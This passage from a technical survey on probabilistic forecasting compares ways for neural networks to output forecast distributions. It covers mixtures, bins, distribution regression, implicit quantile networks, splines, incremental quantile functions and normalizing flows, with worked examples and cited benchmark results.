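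The wrong family can still be the better choice in a small sample. Below roughly 500 outcomes, the fitted normal estimates the 0.99 quantile more accurately than the sample quantile does, despite its bias, because the sample quantile depends on only a few observations. By the same large-sample formulas, the root mean squared error with 1,000 outcomes is 0.22 for the sample quantile and 0.30 for the fitted normal, whose bias is 0.28. With 100,000 outcomes, the errors are 0.02 and 0.28.

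### Mixtures

A mixture is a weighted average of simpler densities. With K normal components, it is

f(y) = π₁N(y; μ₁, σ₁) + … + π_K N(y; μ_K, σ_K),

where N(y; μ, σ) is the normal density and the weights π are positive and sum to 1. Christopher Bishop proposed having a neural network predict all 3K parameters in 1994. The network obtains the weights through a softmax, which exponentiates K numbers and divides each by their total. Training again minimizes −log f(y).

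Two normal components reproduce exactly the two-peaked distribution that the skewed t could not match.

The probability of staying below a threshold is the same weighted average of the components' CDFs. Quantiles have no general formula, but since the CDF always increases, a computer can find them by repeatedly halving an interval. Twenty halvings narrow an interval of length 10 to about 0.00001. Many programs instead draw samples from the mixture and sort them, which is less precise in the tails.

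The mixture likelihood has no maximum, just as with three or more interpolated quantile gaps. Suppose a mixture already fits 1,000 outcomes from a standard normal distribution. Moving a weight of 0.001 to a new component centered exactly on one observation lowers the total log-likelihood of the others by about 1. If that observation is near zero, its own log-likelihood rises by more than this once the new component's standard deviation falls below about 0.0006, and keeps rising without limit as the standard deviation shrinks toward zero. Setting a minimum standard deviation prevents this.

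Components can also go unused. The gradient of the log score with respect to a component's mean is

−r_k(y − μ_k)/σ_k²,

where r_k is the component's share of the density at the outcome, π_k N(y; μ_k, σ_k)/f(y). A component that starts far from the data has a share close to zero, so its gradient is tiny and it may never move to where it would help. A network with four components can therefore end up behaving as if it had one or two.

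### Normal and mixture outputs on stock returns

Large stock-market losses are much more common than a normal distribution implies, so returns are a good test of whether mixtures justify their added complexity. *Heads, Not Backbones* (He and Zhang, 2026) compared three outputs on each of four forecasting networks (TimesNet, DLinear, N-BEATS and iTransformer). The networks forecast monthly S&P 500 returns one to twelve months ahead, using data from 1871 to 2023.

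The first output was a single number, which He and Zhang turned into a distribution by adding normal noise with the standard deviation of the training errors. The second was a normal distribution with a predicted mean and standard deviation, so its spread could vary with the inputs. The third was a mixture of four normals, which let the shape vary too.

On average, the normal output improved the CRPS by about 1.3 percentage points over the point output, and the mixture improved it by another 2.4 points. The number of mixture components (two, four, six or eight) made almost no difference. The mixture's 90% intervals contained between 88% and 93% of outcomes, while those around the point forecasts contained 96%.

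These gains are small, and they are uncertain because the comparison uses only five test periods. The largest gain was 6.4%, for N-BEATS with a mixture one month ahead. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.3% to 3.9%, which includes zero but not the reported gain. He and Zhang explain that they averaged the test periods differently for the gain and the interval, and that results varied greatly between periods. For TimesNet, the corresponding gain was 5.4%, with an interval from 4.8% to 6.4%, which is better evidence that the mixture helped.

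They also conclude that mixtures help most in crises. With TimesNet, the mixture did 13.9% better than the normal output in the 1970s at a twelve-month horizon, but 5.3% worse in the 2008 financial crisis at a one-month horizon.

One month ahead, the mixture's pinball loss was 8.9% lower than the point output's at the 5% level but 7.2% higher at the 1% level. He and Zhang attribute the higher loss to the thin tails of the normal components. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the point output also had normal tails. With TimesNet, returns fell below the mixture's 1% quantile only 0.78% of the time, which suggests that its lower tail was, if anything, too heavy. The quantiles also came from 500 random draws, of which only about five lie below the 1% level.

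The experiment was repeated on four daily series. The table gives the average improvement in CRPS over TimesNet with a point output.

| Series | Point | Normal | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 returns, monthly | −0.09% | 1.18% | 3.59% |
| S&P 500 returns, daily | 0.02% | 0.48% | 0.97% |
| VIX, an index of expected volatility | −0.08% | −24.40% | 3.84% |
| Ten-year US Treasury yield | −2.05% | −4.72% | −0.62% |
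| Euro–dollar returns | 0.00% | −6.96% | −0.06% |

The VIX is usually moderate but occasionally spikes, and a single normal distribution fitted it badly. On euro–dollar returns, the point output performed best and the normal output worst. The paper's text gives slightly different figures, which put the mixture narrowly ahead of the point output, so the two were effectively tied. On Treasury yields, all three outputs did worse than the baseline.

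The order also reversed for GARCH, a classical model in which current volatility depends on recent volatility. For monthly S&P 500 returns one month ahead, GARCH improved on the baseline by 17.0% with constant normal noise, 14.6% with a fitted normal and 12.9% with a mixture. All three beat every network at that horizon but were far worse than the baseline at six and twelve months.

None of the four networks output quantiles. The only model that forecast quantiles directly was CAViaR, a classical model whose CRPS was 10.6% worse than the baseline's. The study supports letting the shape of a density vary, at least for stock returns, but it does not show whether the same networks would have done as well if trained to output quantiles.

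### Probabilities for bins

A binned model makes no assumption about the overall shape. It divides the range of outcomes into K bins with borders b₀ < b₁ < … < b_K, and a softmax turns the network's K outputs into probabilities p₁, …, p_K. Spreading each probability evenly over its bin gives

f(y) = p_k/(b_k − b_{k−1}) for y in bin k.

The log score is −log p_k plus the logarithm of the bin's width. The network cannot change the width, so minimizing this score is the same as training a classifier over the bins. The density in a bin cannot exceed 1/(b_k − b_{k−1}), so the likelihood is bounded, whereas a mixture's can grow without limit.

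To find the probability of staying below a threshold, add up the bins below it and the matching fraction of the bin that contains it. For the household, with bins 0.5 kW wide, the top bin has probability 0.234. Three-fifths of it lies above 3.7 kW, which gives a probability of 0.141, close to the true 0.144. Running the calculation backward gives any quantile:

Q(τ) = b_{k−1} + (b_k − b_{k−1})(τ − F(b_{k−1}))/p_k,

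where k is the bin in which the CDF reaches τ.

TabPFN, the network for tabular data, predicts a histogram. According to its developer, Prior Labs, the bins are narrow where outcomes are common and wide in the tails. The developers set the bin borders before training, at quantiles of the outcomes in their synthetic data, and the software rescales the borders to the mean and standard deviation of each user's data. In the two-cluster example of Landsgesell and colleagues, TabPFN's histogram followed both clusters closely.

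Rescaling can make the bins too wide when the data contain an extreme value. If 999 outcomes are standard normal and one is 1,000, the standard deviation is about 32, so every bin is about 32 times as wide as it would be without that value. Unless the user or the software transforms the outcomes first, most of the data could fall into a few bins.

When the bins cover a fixed range, an outcome beyond the last border has an infinite log score, as it does with a quantile grid that has no tails attached. Moving the border outward prevents this, but if the number of bins stays the same, some must become wider.

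Developers often place the borders at quantiles of the training outcomes, which can leave very wide bins in the tail. *Predicting days alive and out of hospital using ordinal-binning gradient-boosting regression* (2026) used this method to predict how many of 90 days patients would spend alive and out of hospital. So many patients had values in the high eighties that several borders coincided, leaving eight bins instead of 12. The first bin ran from 0 to 75 days, so the model could not distinguish a patient likely to have 10 days alive and out of hospital from one likely to have 70.

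Using more bins, like using more quantile levels, captures finer detail but makes the estimate noisier. *Edge Selection for the Effective use of Piecewise-Constant Distributions* (2025) tested between 32 and 2,048 bins for forecasting events and found that no single number was best on all its data sets. Binned densities with 128 bins and borders at quantiles ranked better on average than a mixture of log-normal distributions.

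Plain likelihood training also ignores the order of the bins. If the outcome falls in bin 50, the loss depends only on the probability assigned to that bin, regardless of whether the rest is in bin 51 or bin 1. Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, replaced each observed outcome with a narrow normal distribution, so that the training target also gave neighboring bins some probability. They wanted only the mean of the forecast and showed that binning shifts it by at most half a bin width if the range is wide enough. The smoothing also adds the variance of that normal distribution to the forecast, which is a drawback for a forecaster who wants the whole distribution.

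### Fixed values or fixed probabilities

A binned model is as discrete as a quantile model. It learns the probabilities of fixed ranges of values, whereas a quantile model learns the values at fixed probability levels. With linear interpolation between the quantiles, both models describe a histogram.

The difference matters for distributions with peaks and valleys. The table compares exact deciles with ten bins of equal width from −4 to 4 for the two-peaked distribution. The network must learn nine numbers for either forecast, since the ten bin probabilities must sum to 1. In the last row, both peaks are a tenth as wide.

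| Quantity | True value | Deciles | Ten bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density at 0 | 0.00027 | 0.063 | 0.0051 |
| Chance of an outcome between −1 and 1 | 2.3% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| Density at −2 and 2 | 0.399 | 0.395 | 0.360 |
| Density at −2 and 2, narrow peaks | 3.99 | 3.95 | 0.625 |

The bins describe the valley much better because they cover it whether or not outcomes occur there. At zero, ten bins are more accurate than even 99 evenly spaced quantile levels, which gave a density of 0.010. The quantiles describe the peaks better, especially when the peaks are narrow, because the quantiles move closer together while the bins keep their width. This favors quantiles for series that are very predictable at some times and uncertain at others, such as solar power, which is always close to zero at midnight.

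How well bins or quantiles describe the tails depends on where the borders or levels are. The company's exponential and Pareto losses had identical deciles, but a bin border at 200 would distinguish them, because the probability of a larger loss is 0.00067 for the exponential and 0.0031 for the Pareto. The forecaster still needs enough data to estimate such small probabilities. A border is most useful at a threshold that matters in practice, such as the rating of a fuse or the height of a flood wall.

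A bin border that suits one company may be useless for another. If all losses doubled, the 0.9 quantile would move from 100 to 200, and a model whose last border is at 200 would put the largest tenth of losses in a single bin. A 0.99 quantile would double along with the losses. Rescaling each series first gives binned models much the same benefit, but it does not help when the spread changes within a series.

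### When to model the CDF instead of the quantiles

Econometricians have studied a close relative of the binned model called distribution regression. It fits a separate yes-or-no regression at each cutoff y, often a logistic one:

log[F(y | x)/(1 − F(y | x))] = θ₀(y) + θ₁(y)x.

One cutoff might be the poverty line, and x might be a person's years of schooling. The regression then gives the probability that someone with x years of schooling has an income below that line. Quantile regression would instead give the income at, say, the tenth percentile for people with that much schooling.

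Koenker and colleagues compared the precision of quantile regression and distribution regression when the outcome is a straight line in x plus logistic noise. At the median and in the middle of the range of x, quantile regression was about 4.8 times as efficient as distribution regression when x explained 90% of the variance, but only 1.1 times as efficient when x explained 10%. Distribution regression could be more efficient at extreme quantile levels. In large samples, the relative efficiency is the same whether the user wants a quantile or a probability. For both methods, the error in the CDF near a given point is the density times the error in the quantile, so the density cancels from the ratio.

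They then made the noise larger in one group of observations than in the other, and gave distribution regression the correct formula for this change. Distribution regression was then almost three times as efficient as quantile regression for some quantiles. It also needed a finer grid of cutoffs, because interpolating between them caused about twice as large a share of its error as interpolating between quantile levels did for quantile regression.

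Leorato and Peracchi (2015), in *Shape Regressions*, calculated how both methods behave in large samples under four slight departures from the straight-line model with logistic noise.

| Departure from the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Spread that changes with x² | Both biased; quantile regression has the lower total error |
| A missing x² term | Both biased; distribution regression has the lower total error |
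| Heavier-tailed noise | Quantile regression is unbiased and more precise |
| A transformed outcome | Distribution regression is unbiased |

The last two results follow from the structure of the models. If the outcome is α + βx plus noise, its τ-quantile is α + βx plus the τ-quantile of the noise. This is a straight line in x whatever the shape of the noise, so quantile regression remains correct. If an increasing function h of the outcome follows this model with logistic noise, the log-odds that the outcome is below y are h(y) − α − βx. These log-odds are linear in x at every cutoff y, even if the analyst does not know h, but the quantiles of the outcome are generally curved in x.

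Quantile regression is therefore the better choice when heavy-tailed noise is expected around a linear trend, and distribution regression is better when the outcome may be on the wrong scale. Leorato and Peracchi also find distribution regression more natural for outcomes that are discrete or censored (known only to lie beyond some limit). In their calculations, quantile regression had the smaller variance overall, so distribution regression is more accurate only when its bias is small enough to offset its larger variance. The calculations cover a single predictor and small departures from a linear model, and a flexible neural network could avoid some of these biases by learning the curves.

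The CDF can be estimated at every threshold instead of on a coarse grid of cutoffs. Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and Chatterjee (2025), in *Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression*, prove that minimizing the total CRPS can be split into a separate least-squares problem at each threshold. The solution changes only at observed outcomes, so it can be computed for every threshold. For bounded outcomes, if the probability of staying below each threshold never decreases from one observation to the next, the average squared distance between the estimated and true CDFs shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/3). The estimated CDF still jumps at past outcomes and is flat between them, so it has no ordinary density.

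## Learning the quantile function at every level

The CRPS splits by quantile level as well as by threshold. For a forecast with quantile function Q,

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ ρ_τ(y − Q(τ)) dτ,

which is twice the average pinball loss over all levels. If the household's peak is 3 kW, the CRPS is 0.26 kW. Levels below 0.5625, whose quantiles lie below the outcome, contribute 0.19 kW of this, and higher levels contribute 0.07 kW. A network that outputs nine deciles minimizes only a nine-point approximation to the integral. Other networks keep the pinball loss but train on all levels, so a user can ask them for any quantile.

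### The level as an input

An implicit quantile network takes the level τ as an extra input and returns a single number, Q(τ). *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for programs that learn to play Atari games, where the uncertain outcome is the future score. *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (Gouttes, Rasul and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to forecasting.

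In their version, a recurrent network condenses the history of a series into a list of numbers. For each observation, the training program draws τ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes 64 cosines, cos(πiτ) for i from 0 to 63. A small layer turns the cosines into factors that rescale the condensed history, and two more layers turn the result into Q(τ). The loss is the pinball loss at τ.

The loss at a single random τ is a noisy measure of the forecast. When the household's peak is 3 kW, the correct forecast has a loss of 0.24 at τ = 0.2 and 0.08 at τ = 0.9. The average over uniform draws of τ is 0.13, half the CRPS, so over many draws the network minimizes the CRPS. Dabney and colleagues point out that the approximation error then depends on the network's size and training, not on how many quantiles it outputs.

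This design does not force Q(τ) to increase with τ. Gouttes and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate quantiles from 100 sampled values rather than computing them directly with the network. This is the rearrangement method of Chernozhukov and colleagues, with random levels instead of an even grid.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Regression via Arbitrary Quantile Modeling*, add a penalty during training wherever the slope of Q is negative. This makes crossing less likely, but quantiles can still cross on a new input. *Deep Non-crossing Quantiles through the Partial Derivative* (2022) instead models the slope ∂Q/∂τ and integrates it to obtain the quantiles, which cannot cross as long as the slope stays positive.

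### Splines

A spline quantile function rules out crossing by construction. In *Probabilistic Forecasting with Spline Quantile Function RNNs* (2019), a network outputs the shape of an increasing curve made of simple pieces. With straight pieces, the curve needs a starting value γ, knots 0 = d₀ < d₁ < … < d_S = 1 and a slope m_s ≥ 0 for each piece. For τ between d_s and d_{s+1},

Q(τ) = γ + Σ_{j<s} m_j(d_{j+1} − d_j) + m_s(τ − d_s).

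The CRPS has a closed formula, so training does not need random levels. Let τ* be the level at which the curve reaches the outcome y, or 0 or 1 if y lies below or above the whole curve. Writing the pinball loss as τ(y − q) + max(q − y, 0) and integrating gives

CRPS = (2τ* − 1)y − 2 ∫₀¹ τQ(τ) dτ + 2 ∫_{τ*}¹ Q(τ) dτ.

Each piece of Q is a straight line, so both integrals are sums of simple polynomials.

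A quantile function with only two pieces fits the household's distribution well by CRPS. The curve rises from 0 to 2 kW between levels 0 and 0.25, and from 2 to 4 kW between levels 0.25 and 1. Its expected CRPS is 0.542 kW, compared with 0.533 kW for the true distribution.

A complete quantile function also lets developers control how forecasts change as new data arrive. In *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026) train a spline forecaster with a penalty on the distance between successive quantile functions for the same day. They can weight the penalty by level, for example to steady the upper quantiles that a warehouse uses to set its stock. In their simulation, two models had almost identical CRPS, but one model's forecasts changed three times as much from one period to the next. A seller who adjusted orders after each revision earned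 0.8% to 3.5% more with the steadier model.

### Adding non-negative steps

Park, Maddix and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Quantile Functions without Quantile Crossing for Distribution-free Time Series Forecasting*, keep a fixed set of levels for training but build the rest of the curve into the output head. The network predicts the lowest quantile and then a non-negative step up to each of the others:

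q₁ = a, q_k = q_{k−1} + s_k, with s_k ≥ 0.

These incremental quantile functions cannot produce crossing quantiles. Straight lines join neighbouring quantiles, and an exponential tail passes through the two outermost quantiles on each side. TabICLv2 builds a similar curve after sorting its outputs, whereas incremental quantile functions keep the quantiles in order throughout training. A more flexible version adds spline knots between the fixed levels and learns the tails, which can be exponential or generalized Pareto. The CRPS has a closed form in each case.

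The tail is still an assumption. For the household, an exponential tail based on the exact deciles puts the 0.99 quantile at 4.52 kW, when the true value is 3.98 kW. It also implies a 5% chance of a peak above 4 kW, which is impossible.

Park and colleagues compared five output heads on the same convolutional network, with training levels 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The table gives the scaled pinball loss (lower is better), averaged over four runs, for four of their data sets.

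| Output head | Electricity | Traffic | Wikipedia | M4 monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained quantiles | 0.047 | 1.483 | 0.136 | 0.087 |
| Incremental | 0.055 | 1.310 | 0.135 | 0.081 |
| Incremental with splines | 0.198 | 0.187 | 0.051 | 0.115 |
| Spline only | 0.379 | 0.193 | 0.176 | 0.120 |
| Normal distribution | 0.129 | 0.154 | 0.360 | 0.149 |

The unconstrained quantiles crossed 42% of the time on the traffic data but at most 1.3% of the time on the other three sets. Incremental steps removed all crossing on the traffic data, but the loss stayed almost seven times that of the spline. On the other three sets, the incremental head performed about as well as the unconstrained one. The low Wikipedia loss for the version with splines is unreliable because its standard deviation across runs was 0.09, larger than the loss.

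Park and colleagues attribute the plain spline's weak results to its movable knots, which are hard to fit, and to its lack of tails. Gouttes and colleagues also compared output heads, using the same recurrent network and untuned settings for each. Their implicit network had a lower CRPS than both a 50-piece spline and DeepAR with a Student's t-distribution on all three data sets. Its lead over DeepAR was clear on traffic (0.139 against 0.172) but small on electricity (0.060 against 0.062), where DeepAR had better 95% intervals.

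### From the slope to the density

All these curves give a density through the same formula, f(y) = 1/Q′(τ), where τ is the level at which Q(τ) = y. In a linear spline, each piece has a constant slope m_s and therefore a constant density 1/m_s, so the full density is a histogram whose bin edges can move with the input. An implicit network has no formula for τ, but if its curve rises everywhere, bisection can find τ, and differentiating the network with respect to τ then gives Q′(τ).

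| Method | Can levels cross? | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit network | Yes | 1/slope where the curve rises |
| Implicit network with slope penalty | Less likely, but yes | 1/slope where the curve rises |
| Linear spline | No | Constant on each piece, zero outside the curve's range |
| Incremental function | No | Constant between levels, with assumed tails |

Where an implicit network's quantile curve falls, the formula 1/Q′(τ) gives a negative density, which *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) calls a mathematical impossibility. Rearranging the curve's values into increasing order gives a valid density. At each y, this density is the sum of 1/|Q′(τ)| over all levels τ where the original curve equals y, but it becomes infinite at values where that curve switches between rising and falling.

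Even a curve that always rises can give a poor density. Suppose a network learns the household's quantile function with a small ripple:

Q̂(τ) = 4√τ + 0.01 sin(50πτ).

No quantile is off by more than 0.01 kW, and none cross. Differentiating the ripple multiplies its height by 50π, so the slope is

Q̂′(τ) = 2/√τ + 1.57 cos(50πτ).

| Level | Fitted quantile (kW) | Fitted density | True density |
|---|---|---|---|
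| 0.24 | 1.96 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.26 | 2.04 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 0.96 | 3.92 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 0.98 | 3.96 | 2.22 | 0.49 |

Between 3.92 and 3.96 kW, the fitted density increases eightfold while the true density barely changes. The ripple raises the expected CRPS by only 0.00002 kW, but it raises the expected log score from 1.19 to about 1.28. This increase is more than two-fifths of the gap between 1.19 and the score of the uniform forecast, which ignores the distribution's shape.

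An implicit network can represent such a ripple, since the fastest of its 64 cosines completes more than 31 cycles between levels 0 and 1 and the ripple completes only 25. Training on the pinball loss does little to remove the ripple. Smoother curves help with a different problem, the jumps between linear pieces. *Learning Quantile Functions for Temporal Point Processes with Recurrent Neural Splines* forecasts when events will happen using a smooth curve whose pieces are ratios of quadratics, and the quantiles still have closed formulas.

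### Training on every level to estimate one

A forecaster who needs only the 0.99 quantile can still benefit from training on the other levels. *Expected Pinball Loss for Quantile Regression and Inverse CDF Estimation* (Narayan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows in a large-sample analysis that minimizing the expected pinball loss over all levels can give a more efficient estimate of a single quantile than minimizing the loss at that level alone.

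A normal distribution shows how this can happen. Suppose the model is Q(τ) = μ + σz(τ), where z(τ) is the standard normal quantile. Training at one level returns the sample quantile. Training at all levels minimizes the CRPS, and for n normal outcomes the variance of the fitted quantile is about

(σ²/n)(1.05 + 0.62z²).

The table lists the resulting standard errors alongside the earlier ones for the sample quantile and maximum likelihood, with 1,000 outcomes and σ = 1.

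| Level | Trained at that level | Trained at all levels | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 0.95 | 0.067 | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| 0.99 | 0.118 | 0.066 | 0.061 |

At level 0.99, training on all levels almost halves the error, bringing it close to that of maximum likelihood. The error falls because the levels share parameters, so outcomes near the median also provide information about the tail. If each level had its own free parameter, training on the other levels would not help.

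The connection must also be roughly correct. In the earlier example, outcomes follow a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and standard deviation 1. With unlimited data, the normal model trained on all levels puts the 0.99 quantile at 2.05, a value that outcomes exceed 2.3% of the time. The true quantile is 2.61, which training at that level alone would find. Fitting the same model by maximum likelihood gives 2.33, which is closer than the CRPS fit because distant outcomes affect maximum likelihood more.

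These results therefore show that training on all levels can be better, but not that it always is. Based on simulated and real data, Narayan and colleagues say their method is likely to do as well or better for a specific quantile. They use deep lattice networks, which interpolate between learned values on a grid of inputs. Requiring those values not to fall as τ rises prevents crossing. The networks can also be designed to favor distributions that differ only in location and scale from one input to another, the kind of connection that helps in the normal example. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) extends lattice networks to forecasts for several time steps.

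### Aurora-X

Aurora-X, the time-series foundation model that Wu and colleagues released in September 2026, applies the implicit approach at a much larger scale, with about one billion parameters. It forecasts in blocks of 48 time steps. For each block, training draws 100 levels uniformly and averages the pinball losses. The head turns each level into 128 cosines and combines them with the network's internal state. A user can then request quantiles at any levels, and the model computes them together without running its main network again.

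Wu and colleagues state that training includes no explicit constraint against quantile crossing. They do not report how often it occurs, so a user who needs a valid distribution should check for it and sort the quantiles.

Aurora-X's accuracy shows that a continuous output can compete with a fixed grid. On GIFT-Eval, its pinball loss relative to a simple seasonal forecast was 0.4665, against 0.4669 for TiRex-2, a model with fixed quantile levels. A version of Toto 2.0 fine-tuned for the benchmark scored 0.4634. On a second benchmark, FEV-Bench, Aurora-X had the lowest loss of 12 models. The models differ in size and training, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the output head.

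Wu and colleagues compared implicit, fixed-quantile, mixture and flow-based heads on the same main network, but they reported only the accuracy of the medians. Their results therefore cannot show which head gives the best tails or densities.

### Which complaints remain

These methods can forecast the quantile at any level, not only at a fixed set of levels. A user who wants an 80% interval can request levels 0.1 and 0.9 even if training never drew those exact values. The user can also request level 0.9999, but the tails remain difficult to learn. Of the 100 levels that Aurora-X draws per block, on average only one is above 0.99. An implicit network that is continuous in τ also has a finite output at τ = 1, so its distribution has an upper limit that nobody set deliberately. An incremental function also relies on an assumption about the tails, but that assumption is explicit.

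Learning the quantile function at every level only partly solves the problem of obtaining a density. Splines with positive slopes and incremental functions with positive steps give a density at almost every point, though it is coarse if there are few pieces. Implicit networks give a usable density only where their curves rise, and the training loss does little to make it accurate, as the ripple example shows.

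The third complaint still applies to these models, since developers train them by minimizing pinball loss or the CRPS instead of maximizing likelihood. They could use the likelihood, since a linear spline with positive slopes has log score log m_s for an outcome in piece s, where m_s is the slope of that piece. But a piece could then collapse around a single observation, as interpolated quantiles can. Normalizing flows also learn an increasing function, and developers can train them on either the likelihood or the CRPS.

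## Normalizing flows as forecast densities

A normalizing flow is an increasing function that turns a draw from a simple distribution, usually the standard normal, into a draw of the forecast variable. The function has an inverse, so a forecaster can also compute the exact density of any outcome. Arpogaus and colleagues proposed a flow to address all three of their criticisms of quantile regression.

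### From a normal draw to a density

Let Z be a standard normal variable with density φ and CDF Φ, and let the outcome be Y = T(Z), where T is smooth and increasing. The outcome is at most y exactly when Z is at most T⁻¹(y), so

F(y) = Φ(z), with z = T⁻¹(y).

The slope of the inverse function at y is 1/T′(z). Differentiating the CDF therefore gives the change-of-variables formula,

f(y) = φ(z)/T′(z).

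*Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) explains that T moves a small interval around z to an interval around y that holds the same probability. The density therefore falls where T stretches the interval and rises where T compresses it.

For example, the map T(z) = z + 0.1z³ turns a standard normal z into an outcome, and its slope is 1 + 0.3z². At z = 1 the outcome is 1.1, its density is the normal density divided by the slope, 0.242/1.3 ≈ 0.186, and its cumulative probability is Φ(1) ≈ 0.841. The normal 0.95 quantile is 1.645, so the outcome's 0.95 quantile is T(1.645) ≈ 2.09. Applying T to a random draw of z simulates an outcome. Finding the chance of exceeding a threshold requires the inverse of T. For a threshold of 2, solving z + 0.1z³ = 2 gives z ≈ 1.595, so the chance is 1 − Φ(1.595) ≈ 5.5%.

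| z | Outcome y | CDF | Slope T′(z) | Density | Standard normal density at y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.841 | 1.3 | 0.186 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.977 | 2.2 | 0.025 | 0.0079 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 0.9987 | 3.7 | 0.0012 | 0.00000004 |

For a forecast, the map has to depend on the inputs x. A simple version is

T(z; x) = a(x) + b(x)(z + c(x)z³), with b > 0 and c ≥ 0.

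A neural network takes the inputs and outputs a, b and c. When c = 0, the forecast is a normal distribution with mean a and standard deviation b. Suppose the network predicts a = 80 euros, b = 10 euros and c = 0.1 for tomorrow's electricity price. The 0.95 quantile is then 100.9 euros. If b is 30 euros and a and c stay the same, the quantile is 142.7 euros.

### Building and training the map

The cubic map always produces a symmetric distribution with one peak. Papamakarios and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible map can turn a normal variable into any distribution with a positive density, under mild smoothness conditions. But the map's slope may have to change sharply. For the distribution with peaks at −2 and 2, the slope has to be about 1,490 at z = 0, where the map crosses the low-density region between the peaks, and 0.80 at the peaks.

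Developers can make a map flexible while keeping it increasing in several ways. A spline joins simple increasing pieces, as in spline quantile functions. A monotone network uses only positive weights and increasing activation functions. Developers can also apply several increasing maps in succession, in which case the slopes multiply and their logarithms add.

Arpogaus and colleagues used Bernstein polynomials and built the map in the opposite direction, from the outcome to the normal variable. They first rescale the outcome to u = a(x)y − b(x), with a > 0, and then compute

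g(u) = Σ ϑ_k · C(M, k) · u^k (1 − u)^(M−k),

where k runs from 0 to M and C(M, k) is the binomial coefficient. The slope of g is M times a weighted average of the differences ϑ_{k+1} − ϑ_k, so increasing coefficients guarantee an increasing polynomial. If the coefficients are evenly spaced, g is a straight line and the forecast is normal. Arpogaus and colleagues set M = 16, which required 20 network outputs for each half-hour. They forced the polynomial to run from −3 or below to 3 or above, so it shapes at least the middle 99.7% of the distribution. Outside that range they continued it as a straight line.

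To train a flow by maximum likelihood, developers minimize the log score. If z(y) is the map from outcome to normal variable, the score is

−log f(y) = z(y)²/2 − log z′(y) + 0.92.

The first term is smallest when the map sends every outcome to zero, but such a map would be flat, making the second term infinite. Minimizing the sum makes the transformed outcomes look like standard normal draws. In the cubic example, an outcome of 1.1 has a log score of 1.68, slightly worse than the 1.52 of a standard normal forecast. For an outcome of 5.7, the log score is 6.7, compared with 17.2 for the standard normal.

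Likelihood training requires only the map from y to z and its slope, but sampling requires the inverse map, from z to y. High-order Bernstein polynomials have no closed-form inverse, so Arpogaus and colleagues compute it numerically.

### A quantile function on another scale

The level of an outcome is τ = Φ(z), which links a one-dimensional flow directly to its quantile function:

Q(τ) = T(Φ⁻¹(τ)) and T(z) = Q(Φ(z)).

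*Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) uses this construction to describe the only increasing map between two given distributions. For the household's peak demand, the map is T(z) = 4√Φ(z), and T(0) is the median, 2.83 kW. The slope of T at z = 0 is 1.13, so the density at the median is 0.399/1.13 ≈ 0.354 per kilowatt, which agrees with y/8.

If the flow starts from a uniform variable between 0 and 1 instead of a normal one, T is the quantile function itself. The change-of-variables formula then becomes f(y) = 1/Q′(F(y)), which turns any smooth quantile function into a density. A spline quantile function with positive slopes is therefore a flow, even if it isn't called one, whichever score its developers train it on.

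The choice of starting variable affects the tails of the forecast. If a map starts from a normal variable, its output has no upper limit unless the map flattens out, whereas the output of a continuous implicit quantile network always has an upper limit.

### Training a flow on quantile losses

In *Autoregressive Quantile Flows for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Si, Bishop and Kuleshov (2021) train flows without using the likelihood. For a single outcome, they offer two procedures.

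Forward training fits the quantile function by minimizing the pinball loss at random quantile levels, as in an implicit quantile network. Si and colleagues say their method generalizes such networks.

Reverse training models the CDF. The program draws a threshold x from a range around the outcome y and takes the squared difference between F(x) and the step 1{y ≤ x}. If the household's peak is 3 kW, the correct forecast has a loss of 0.063 at a threshold of 2 kW and 0.055 at 3.5 kW. The average loss over thresholds from 0 to 4 kW is 0.065, and multiplying it by the width of the range gives the CRPS, 0.26 kW. Thresholds outside the range contribute nothing to the loss, so a range that is too narrow leaves the tails untrained.

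The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss, so both procedures have the same ideal solution. Neither needs the slope of the map during training. Likelihood training must compute z from each observed outcome, so developers usually build the network in that direction and may then have no formula for sampling. Forward training lets them build a flexible network in the sampling direction. This saves little work for a single outcome variable, since automatic differentiation supplies the slope and bisection the inverse. It saves more with many variables, where the slope becomes the determinant of a matrix.

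The density is still available after training, as 1/Q′, but it can be poor. Si and colleagues trained the same flow on small images of handwritten digits, once by likelihood and once on the quantile loss. The quantile loss improved the CRPS from 2.31 to 2.16 and made generated digits harder to distinguish from real ones, reducing a classifier's accuracy from 98% to 78%. But the log-likelihood, for which higher is better, fell from −45 to −6,187. It fell much less on a larger set of digit images. The ripple in the household's quantile function made its density worse in the same way.

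### Accuracy of quantile flows

Si and colleagues tested both procedures on small regression data sets, holding out a quarter of each for testing. One method they compared against fitted a separate model for each of 99 quantile levels. The table gives results for a data set on yachts, with 308 rows, and one on Boston house prices, with 506. Calibration error is the average gap between a quantile's stated level and the share of outcomes that fall below that quantile.

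| Measure | Normal | 99 separate quantiles | Mixture | Flow, forward | Flow, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yachts, CRPS | 0.443 | 0.381 | 0.282 | 0.275 | 0.415 |
| Yachts, calibration error | 0.097 | 0.100 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.116 |
| Boston, absolute error | 3.909 | 3.398 | 2.933 | 2.215 | 2.611 |
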